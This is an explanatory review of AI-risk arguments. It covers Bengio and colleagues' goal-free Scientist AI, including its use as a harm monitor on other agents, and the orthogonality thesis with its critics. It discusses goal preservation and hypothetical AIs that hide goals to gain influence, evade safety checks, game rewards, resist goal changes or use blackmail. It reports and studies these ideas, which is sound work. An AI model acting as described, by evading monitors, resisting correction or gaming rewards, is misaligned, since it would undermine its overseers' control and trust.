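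Developers could leave all of these decisions to people, which would make the system somewhat slower and less accurate. If they let the system decide, it starts to steer, with accuracy as its goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. A system that forecasts a town's demand for electricity, for example, would make smaller errors if everyone in the town kept to a fixed schedule. Pretraining alone gives a model no such incentive, because its predictions can't change the text it has to predict. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for accurately predicting things it can influence.

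### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can influence the world just by answering questions, if people act on the answers. Suppose it publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 2%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If the forecast is 98%, they rush to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 98%. Both forecasts are accurate, because each matches the bank's true chance of failing once that forecast is published. They also have the same expected log loss, 0.14 bits, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

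A system might choose its forecast by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it for the effect of publishing it. If it started at 5% it could end up at 2%, and if it started at 90% it could end up at 98%. Whether the bank survived would then depend on an accident of the system's design. Its operators could tell it to choose the forecast that saves the bank, but they would be adding a preference about what should happen, which the aim of accuracy doesn't provide.

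The result can be worse if a system picks the forecast with the lowest expected log loss. Suppose the two accurate forecasts were a 10% and a 99% chance of failure. Their expected losses are 0.47 and 0.08 bits, because an almost certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. The system would publish 99% and the bank would almost certainly fail, even though nobody had given the system any goal except accuracy.

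Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because publishing it changes the outcome. For example, a road might jam 90% of the time if the published chance of a jam is below one half, but only 10% of the time if the published chance is one half or more, because most drivers then stay away. Whatever number the system publishes will be wrong. It could make an accurate forecast and keep it secret, but then drivers couldn't use it.

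### A predictor designed to have no goals

Bengio and colleagues propose building a powerful predictor, Scientist AI, that avoids these problems. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. Its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would instead treat the fact that someone wrote a sentence as an observation to explain, and the truth of the sentence as only one possible explanation.

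Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the system's effects on the world to its answers, and tries to exclude goals. They say a system has a goal if it favours one outcome over another, and by this test ordinary log loss is neutral. But if developers counted the loss on rainy days twice, a system would learn to report a 67% chance of rain when the evidence was evenly balanced, and would in that sense have a preference.

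The system would also help choose experiments. It would estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty about the competing theories, as in the example of the bridge, and suggest the more informative ones. People would then decide which to carry out. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan from one to the next.

To deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, users would ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. For the bank, this question has a single correct answer, perhaps a 10% chance of failure. The system can then no longer decide the bank's fate by choosing which forecast to give, but the answer may still be unsafe to publish. If depositors panic at 10%, the published forecast will be wrong and the bank may fail anyway. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system estimate whether releasing the answer could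 cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the main objections to their proposal. One is that the guarantee of one correct answer per question applies only to a perfectly trained system, which a real neural network will only approximate. They reply that more computing power brings the network closer to the ideal, whereas they expect more computing power to make agents more dangerous. But a question has no correct answer if it assumes something the system considers impossible, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero. Any answer would fit the training objective, so the system would have to reject such questions.

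One of the system's theories might also contain a hidden agent, which predicts well for a while in order to gain influence later. Bengio and colleagues answer that a theory with hidden goals takes more bits to describe, so it starts with a much lower probability. This is a good reason to expect an ideal predictor to give such theories little weight, but a weaker reason to expect the same of a real network, which never compares all the possible theories. Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

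The hardest objection to answer is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could query it for the probability that each action would achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one, add the result to the next query and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the combined system would pursue whatever goal its user typed in, with all of the predictor's skill. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say that preventing it would take laws and security measures as well as technical safeguards.

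One of those safeguards is to use Scientist AI as a check on other AI systems, including agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. It would need to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking, or the agent might find a way around it. It can allow for disagreement about what counts as harm by considering every plausible interpretation of a safety rule. But however good its predictions were, people would still have to write the rule and decide how much risk to accept.

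## The orthogonality thesis: what it says and the arguments for it

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. If it did, nobody would need to check the plans of highly capable AI agents. Bostrom writes that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with" almost any final goal. "In principle" makes this a claim about which agents are possible, and "more or less" leaves room for exceptions.

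Bostrom gives a few of these exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal also counts as an agent's own only if it guides the agent's decisions, and guiding decisions takes computing power and perhaps some intelligence. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints "weak", but he dropped the word from the same passage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Lincoln Cannon objects that the exceptions defeat the thesis, because a vast range of goals cannot go with a vast range of minds. His reason is true, since most describable goals are too long to fit in any given memory. But the worry about superintelligence is that a highly intelligent agent might have a simple and harmful goal, and limited memory doesn't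 rule that out.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also thinks that the thesis is false taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The first condition excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. The second excludes the desire to be stupid or to impress people who want the agent to be less capable. Armstrong leaves out agents of low intelligence because one can always make an agent stupider.

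### Possible, efficient or typical

Even with these exceptions, people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility version | For almost any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it. | Many ordinary goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong form | Such an agent need not be any less efficient than agents with other goals. | A reason why wanting paperclips, for example, must make an agent worse at planning |
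| Practical version | In the AI systems people will really build, greater ability does not tend to bring good goals. | Evidence that more capable systems reliably have better goals |

The strong form comes from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to write. In this form, the only obstacle to pursuing a goal well is how hard the goal is to achieve. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, whatever its motives. Making paperclips is much easier, so an agent that wanted only paperclips would not need a complicated design or any blind spots.

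The possibility version and the strong form could both be true even if the practical version is false. Suppose developers build 500 less capable AI systems, 250 of which have good goals, and 500 more capable ones, 495 of which have good goals. The five capable systems with bad goals show that such systems are possible, and they may be just as efficient as the other 495. But good goals are much more common among the capable systems, so the practical version is false.

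Other writers divide the thesis in similar ways. The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts "logical" orthogonality, which is roughly the possibility version, but rejects "empirical" orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary goals would survive realistic training and competition. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes designing an agent for any chosen goal, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires, from designing one that can switch between goals while it runs.

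Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "strong" and "weak" in another sense. Their strong thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their weak thesis is that each such combination is possible in at least one environment. They argue that the strong thesis fails when an AI has powerful rivals, because the AI may give up part of its goal to make its promises believable. They accept the thesis in full for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent in its environment.

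### From possible to likely

Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that people in the effective altruism movement often confuse different versions of the orthogonality thesis. In Cooper's account, they defend the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have bad goals, then treat it as support for the bolder claim that there is a substantial chance of bad goals, or even that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. When challenged on the bolder claims, they can go back to defending only the modest one.

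The name makes this mistake easier, because some statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll that Cooper ran, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. When Cooper worded the options differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples were tiny and the results conflict, but they suggest that readers don't agree on what the thesis claims.

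Armstrong's original claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals is also ambiguous. It could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which is what his arguments address. It could also mean that knowing how intelligent an agent is gives almost no information about what it wants, which would need evidence about real agents.

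Critics can overstate the thesis too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes it as an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. Some connection between the two would refute that version but not Bostrom's, which allows exceptions and concerns only what is possible.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more careful reading of the thesis, that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On this reading, the thesis is a reason not to be extremely confident that a new AI has good goals, but it doesn't give the probability that the AI has bad ones.

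The thesis also allows for good goals. If a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, it can have the goal of helping people, and Arbital lists this among the thesis's main implications. How hard it would be to give an AI that goal is a separate question. Bostrom says the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings.

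### The number of possible minds

The argument from the number of possible minds is older than the thesis's name. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky considers all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are more than 2^1,000,000,000,000 descriptions of that length, a number with about 300 billion digits, so a claim that no mind has a certain property has an enormous number of chances to be false. Yudkowsky concludes that there is a possible mind with almost any consistent property, which would include wanting paperclips above everything else.

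The argument works well against the assumption that other minds must resemble human ones. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that even a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find the women attractive. Assuming that any intelligent being would find paperclips boring may be a similar mistake.

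However, a large number of minds does not guarantee that any of them combines a particular goal with high intelligence. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many, but even infinitely many minds might not include that combination, just as the infinitely many even numbers greater than 2 include no primes.

Arbital's editors test the argument by applying it to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Some possible minds presumably believe this, but the mistake might prevent them from being very intelligent. The number of possible minds won't persuade someone who thinks wanting paperclips is a similar defect. The argument therefore makes it plausible that some mind wants only paperclips, but it doesn't show that such a mind could be highly intelligent, which even the possibility version of the thesis requires.

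The argument is weaker still as evidence about which goals are likely. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares using it this way to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists point out that very few possible arrangements of amino acids make a working protein, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. They ignore that evolution keeps small improvements to proteins that already work, rather than picking arrangements at random. AI developers don't pick minds at random either, since they start from existing systems and train them on data that people produced.

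There is also no single correct way to pick a goal at random. *Counting arguments in AI safety* makes this point with a classic puzzle about the chords of a circle, which are straight lines joining two points on its edge. Suppose someone draws an equilateral triangle inside the circle, with its corners on the edge. The chance that a random chord is longer than the triangle's side depends on how one picks the chord:

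- It is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the edge.
- It is 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre.
- It is 1/4 if one picks a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint.

Similarly, the share of possible goals that are good depends on how one lists them, so any estimate of what an AI will want has to start from the process that produces its goals.

Gyges thinks the case for near-certain catastrophe from AI is basically a counting argument. Some of the texts Gyges quotes fit this description, such as a warning about superintelligences with a "randomly generated utility function". But there are other reasons to expect bad goals, including arguments about how training goes wrong, and the objection to counting arguments doesn't refute them.

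### Formulas that accept any goal

A better argument for the possibility version gives examples of highly intelligent agents that could have any goal. In the formula for expected utility, we can replace the utility function U without changing the probabilities or the rule for choosing the best action. AIXI likewise maximises whatever reward it receives. If these formulas describe the most intelligent agents possible, and work equally well for paperclips and human happiness, then a highly intelligent agent need not care about happiness.

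This argument also passes the arithmetic test, because nobody has a formula for an otherwise excellent agent in which the answer to 2 + 2 can be set freely.

Some agent designs may not be able to have every goal. AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can only pursue goals that it can measure in its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. According to Arbital, it would be hard to give it a goal that depends on the number of diamonds in the world instead. The orthogonality thesis can still be true, because it requires only that, for each goal, some possible agent has it.

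The more serious limit is computing power. Arbital's entry reports that in early 2017, the best available formulas for agents that reason reliably about their own future versions took roughly doubly exponential time. If a problem of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, a problem of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps, and the number of steps for a problem of size 10 has 309 digits. A real agent would need shortcuts, and according to the entry, there is no apparent reason why these should work for agents that protect life but not for agents that make paperclips.

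Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, was less confident when he commented on the entry. He thought it possible that efficient agents could have only certain kinds of goals, perhaps ones about their own sensory data, because developers can check and reinforce those most easily. That would be bad for people, because he thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be ruled out as goals.

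Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how efficient a paperclip maximiser would have to be for the thesis to count as true. Yudkowsky suggested 95% of the efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had in mind an efficiency gap that shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. Even if 50% efficiency were enough, he thought the thesis would be "very likely" but 99% confidence in it would be far too high.

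### Paid to make paperclips

The main argument for the strong form compares two motives for doing the same job. Imagine that aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. The argument then has four steps:

1. People could work out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips, and would have no special difficulty in thinking about it.
2. To do so, they would need to answer two questions: how many paperclips would a given plan produce, and which plan would produce a very large number?
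3. The answers depend on facts about metal, machines and markets, not on why someone is asking.
4. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore answer these questions as well as the paid planners could.

If this is right, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips could work out anything that another superintelligence could work out for pay. It would also do other things that helped it make paperclips. People working for the aliens would still stop to eat, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved, and the agent would maintain its own equipment for the same reason.

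The comparison also shows that wanting paperclips, unlike getting sums wrong, need not make someone less capable. A person who came to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon make mistakes in designing a factory, but they could come to want paperclips and still do arithmetic as well as before.

Arbital's editors argue that an agent that cares only about paperclips would still study electromagnetism if doing so led to more paperclips. They are replying to the objection that good scientists need curiosity, which such an agent would lack. If the critic can see that curiosity is useful, so can a sufficiently intelligent agent. This is a good answer for an agent that is already very capable, but it is less convincing for a beginner, which may not know that a subject will turn out to be useful and so might never study it.

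The argument therefore shows that a skilled planner could pursue almost any goal, but not that a system could become a skilled planner while wanting only paperclips. It also leaves open whether the agent would keep its goal after thinking about it. Arbital's editors accept this as a test of the strong form of the thesis, which would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by failing to notice something about itself.

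### Reason and desire

A philosophical argument for the thesis comes from David Hume, who argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can work out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his debts because he wants to know how much money will pay them. If he didn't care about his debts or anything connected with them, the total would not lead him to act.

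Hume adds that a desire does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false and reason cannot contradict it. Reason can only correct the beliefs that accompany a desire. A person who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it isn't, and a person who chooses a means that won't work will drop it when they see this. Hume therefore holds that a desire involving no such mistake is not contrary to reason, even if someone would rather let the whole world be destroyed than have a finger scratched.

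If Hume is right that beliefs and reasoning cannot create a new final desire, and greater intelligence only improves beliefs and reasoning, then making an agent more intelligent will not by itself change what it ultimately wants. An agent that starts out wanting paperclips could become very intelligent and still want them. This supports the possibility version of the thesis but not the practical one, because ability and good goals could still go together for some other reason, for example if the developers who were best at producing one were also best at producing the other.

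Hume also argues that reason can seem to produce good motives because some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. This may bear on a point in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024), which cites as apparent evidence against the thesis the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what the Nazis were doing, and ordinary human decency made them care. An AI with the same insight might lack that decency. There were also exceptions, and Armstrong's list of brilliant people with bad aims includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who became a Nazi.

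Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true without it:

- Beliefs about what is good might motivate an agent, but a stronger desire could outweigh them. An agent might feel some pull to spare a forest and still cut it down because it wants paperclips more.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it.
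- Someone might build an intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and that could pursue any goal.

Each of these needs its own argument. They show only that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false.

The thesis does not make morality relative either. A paperclip maximiser doesn't need a morality of its own in which paperclips are good, or any other opinion about what is good. It only has to work out which action leads to the most paperclips, and then do it. If it melts down a hospital for the steel, we can infer from its choice that the hospital contained usable steel, but not whether melting it down was right. Arbital's editors conclude that the existence of such an agent would not count against objective moral truths, only against the view that those truths motivate everyone who understands them.

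### Whether people could build such agents

Armstrong's paper moves in three steps from agents that could exist in theory to ones that people might build. The first, theoretical step starts with AIXI, which could pursue any measurable goal but cannot exist. Armstrong therefore imagines asking something like AIXI to design an agent that could exist and would pursue a goal G as well as possible. If it succeeded, the agent it designed would be highly intelligent and have that goal.

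Anyone who thinks no such agent is possible has to say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail even if it spent a million years and vast resources on the task. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe. He acknowledges that these failures all follow from the original denial, so they show how much the denial implies but are not separate evidence against it.

In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build AI with human-level ability, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a person's brain would presumably keep that person's goals. Designers could widen the range further by turning means into ends. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything the gunman demands in order to stay alive, without becoming less intelligent. Designers could build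 both roles into one program, with a simple part that counts paperclips and punishes the clever part whenever production falls. The clever part might make paperclips only to avoid punishment, but the program as a whole would have paperclips as its goal.

The third step extends the argument to superintelligence. Armstrong mainly argues against the claim that every superintelligence people design will end up with one of a small set of goals. For that claim to be true, nearly all designers who tried to give it a different goal would have to fail, even if they saw the problem coming. Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against the more modest claim that a superintelligence could not have goals from some large categories. Cooper adds that the argument does not rule out a moderate or even strong tendency towards certain goals.

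Armstrong also argues that if the thesis is false, nobody can build an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. With an oracle, people could turn a human-level AI with any goal G into a superintelligence with that goal, much as a short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The AI would ask the oracle what each option would lead to, then choose the one that best achieves G.

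This is a better argument from the prediction view to the orthogonality thesis than the claim that intelligence contains no goals. If a superintelligent predictor can exist without any goals of its own, then very capable agents with almost any goal can exist too, because a human-level AI with such a goal could consult the predictor. One gap in this argument is that the AI still has to think of the options. If it thinks of 100 plans, the predictor can identify the best of them, but a superintelligent planner might have found a better one. The AI could narrow the gap by asking the predictor what the world's best engineers would suggest.

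Armstrong says his arguments do not prove the thesis for AI systems that people could build, though they make it more likely. He sees the thesis mainly as a warning to developers that intelligence will not provide good goals by itself.

Dung bases an argument on reinforcement learning, which developers already use to train AI. Developers can choose almost any reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour, and the system can become excellent at maximising it. Dung treats the reward function as the counterpart of a final goal, and skill in maximising it as the counterpart of intelligence. If these comparisons hold, goals and intelligence are independent in these systems.

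Systems that learn from a badly chosen reward are good examples of the orthogonality thesis. Some have learned to exploit a flaw in a video game's scoring, in one case by moving in circles forever. They can become superhumanly good at collecting points while playing the game in a way that makes no sense, and their skill does not correct the goal.

Dung describes this evidence as tentative. One practical limit is that rewards must not be too rare. If an untrained system chooses at random and needs 20 correct two-way choices in a row to get any reward, it will succeed about once in a million attempts and have very little to learn from. The comparison also depends on defining a goal modestly, as a pattern in what a system does. A system that learned to collect points might not want points in any richer sense.

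Dung leaves open the larger question of whether almost any reward function could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A program can excel at one video game by learning only what affects its score, but a system that can also run a company or do scientific research may need much richer training. Today's language models don't settle the question, because much of their breadth comes from pretraining on human writing.

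## Whether a more intelligent agent would reconsider its goals

Even if a system could become superintelligent while wanting only paperclips, it might stop wanting them once it thought about whether they were worth making. People sometimes give up an ambition after thinking it over, and a superintelligence should be better at thinking things over than people are.

### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

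Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. Premise 1 concerns general intelligence, since a superintelligence outdoes people in virtually all domains of interest. Premise 2 concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a goal without questioning it. If so, the argument is invalid even if both premises are true, because "intelligence" changes meaning between them. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't make the argument valid, because premise 2 would then cover only part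 of what a superintelligence can do.

The obvious way to repair the argument is to use one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1. AlphaZero, for example, is superhuman at chess and Go but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its need for electricity. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why an AI that can widen its view like the general wouldn't also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

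The comparison partly weakens their argument, because a general can give up a battle to win the war without asking whether the war is just.

Müller and Cannon doubt premise 2 when both premises are read as being about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was a waste of time. Their main example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary program with superhuman instrumental intelligence and the goal of winning at Go. On the standard view, it could realise that it would win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of realisation but not the second.

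### Why an agent might keep its goal

They list four possible explanations of why a general intelligence would not act on better goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds to each:

- **It cannot reflect on its goals.** Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can.
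- **It can reflect on them but doesn't.** He leaves this open. People find it useful to step back from their lives now and then, and a superintelligence might too, but this could depend on its design.
- **It reflects on them but never revises them.** This is close to his own view, though he allows for exceptions when an agent has to deal with other powerful agents.
- **It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.** He rejects this because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

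His case for the third explanation rests on goal preservation, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its present final goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. If U is its present utility function and V is the new one, it will switch only if

E[U | switch to V] > E[U | keep U],

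where E stands for the expected value. U appears on both sides because the agent has not switched yet. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal, however carefully it reflects. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. It is therefore an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different final goals to pursue similar instrumental ones.

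The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent could not see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if an agent switched goals for this reason, its final goal had all along been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals.

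Häggström also finds Müller and Cannon's claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go player ambiguous. It could mean that the program can't consider a thought, or that it can't conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider every thought on their list, but intelligence also involves rejecting false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström suggests that "killing all humans has negative utility" may also be false for the Go player. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, then it has a utility of zero.

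By reducing "utility", Müller and Cannon obviously did not mean winning less at Go. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, Häggström has a better answer, which is that the program could work out that killing everyone would reduce utility but would have no reason to care. This answer also makes the line between the two sets of thoughts less arbitrary, because the program can have all of them but only some help it win. It needs to know that someone might switch it off, but deciding whether Go matters would not help it choose a better move.

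### Whether all intelligence serves a goal

Häggström goes further and denies that general intelligence contains anything beyond instrumental intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. If he is right, both premises are about the same kind of intelligence after all.

Whether this begs the question depends on what it means to serve a goal. In a loose sense, nearly all thinking serves a goal. A lawyer who considers becoming a teacher may be trying to live well. But this kind of thinking can change what the lawyer wants, so Müller and Cannon could accept the claim in this sense. In a stricter sense, thinking serves only final goals that it cannot change. That would support premise 2, but Müller and Cannon dispute exactly this, so to assume it is to beg the question. Häggström's examples can't establish it either, because he stipulates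 that the agents in them do everything for the sake of paperclips.

His defence would need only the weaker claim that an agent could have all the abilities that make up general intelligence and use them all for a single fixed goal. Such an agent would fit both premises without any change in the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon would then have to show that reflecting would change the agent's goal, which does not follow from its being able to reflect.

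### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers without wanting to follow their advice. If it wanted only paperclips, it might write the papers to earn money for steel, but it would normally have no reason to become the kind of agent they recommended.

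Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply. They say that moral insight without moral motivation is an extra assumption that needs its own defence, and that anyone who makes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis says that an agent could know killing is wrong and not care, so the reply is not an alternative to it. Müller and Cannon are right that this possibility needs defending. Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on.

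The other repair they consider is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave an agent with nothing to reflect on. Defenders of the thesis don't need relativism either, since the thesis is compatible with objective moral truths.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and does nothing on the second day, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The paper argues that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time. It concludes that a superintelligence would not be instrumentally irrational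 to abandon its goals, but doesn't predict that one would.

Their argument resembles a standard view of what instrumental rationality requires. Someone who wants to run a marathon and believes she must train for it, but doesn't intend to train, is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on the "wide-scope" view, she can become coherent by intending to train, by ceasing to believe that training is necessary, or by giving up the marathon. On this view, giving up a goal can restore coherence just as well as pursuing it.

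In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem*, one reader objects that keeping a goal is a means to achieving it. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't finish it without pressing. Southan and colleagues reply that the usual rule about means does not apply when the means is the goal itself, because by the time Marian leaves the wall unfinished, she no longer has the goal of finishing it. The reader has the better argument, because on the first day Marian wants a blue wall, and losing that desire does nothing to get the wall painted.

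The disagreement is about which goal an agent uses to judge its future. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips a day for 10 days. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100. If it switches to baking cakes after the first day, it will make 10. Judged by its present goal, switching is worse because it means 90 fewer paperclips. If it instead judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it loses nothing by switching, as long as the cakes go well. Such an agent would have a reason to adopt goals that were very easy to achieve.

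An agent therefore preserves its goals if it judges the future by its present ones, as expected-utility maximisers normally do, but intelligence alone does not guarantee goal preservation. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to show that rational choice is biased towards preserving desires, even if the desires are random. This bias is only a tendency, and designers may be able to remove it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert certain goals into versions that give an agent no reason to resist changes to them.

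### When changing a goal is the best way to achieve it

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may have a reason to change that goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser. It can read the captive's code, so the captive can't pretend to obey. If the captive changes its final goal to preserving ecosystems, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. If the captive refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the captive rewrites its goal.

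This works under causal and evidential decision theory. Häggström notes that it seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach whose supporters want agents to be immune to this kind of blackmail.

Miller and colleagues describe more ordinary reasons for an AI to rewrite its goals. They argue that in most cases an AI would do this only if it expects the change to help it achieve its old goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its goals.

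One of their examples is an AI that changes its goals to make a promise credible. Suppose the AI will gain 100 paperclips if Alice helps it, and it offers her a reward that would use up 20. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only lose it paperclips, so it won't. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. The AI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. It would then prefer to give her the reward, so Alice would help, and it would end up with 80 paperclips instead of none.

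An AI could use the same method to make its threats believable or to get better terms in a negotiation. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents do this, they will get nothing.

A series of such changes can turn a goal into its opposite. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both rewrite their goals to value the two products equally. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They calculate that peace would bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was the best option by the goals it had at the time. It could have prevented this by ruling out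 any later change that was bad for its original goal, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

Miller and colleagues expect that if competition is fierce enough, the surviving AIs will give up nearly all of their original goals in favour of ones that help them influence other agents. They might all end up with almost the same goals. More intelligent AIs would better understand how to gain influence this way, so their goals would depend partly on their intelligence. This is an exception to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis that Miller and colleagues discuss, but it gives little reason to expect intelligence to bring good goals, because competition might favour AIs that are good at blackmail as well as ones that keep their promises.

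### Goals that change with understanding

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general AI might change its final goal simply by learning more about the world. His two reasons concern what a goal means and whether it is valid.

To maximise paperclips, an AI has to decide what counts as a paperclip. In an example that Totschnig takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the AI has to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip if there is no paper left and nobody to use it. If it decides that it isn't, it won't turn the whole universe into bent wire. A more technical definition would not fully solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If an 18th-century chemist had left instructions about phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, someone following them today would have to guess what the chemist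 would have wanted. Miller and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of souls in heaven discovers that there is no heaven.

An agent that is unsure what its goal means can't simply use that goal to choose between interpretations, so trying to preserve the goal gives it no clear guidance here. Totschnig is therefore right that designers may be unable to predict what a learning system will end up doing, even if the wording of its goal never changes. But the new interpretation need not be any better for people, since an AI that decided paperclips require paper, for example, might cover the planet with paper mills.

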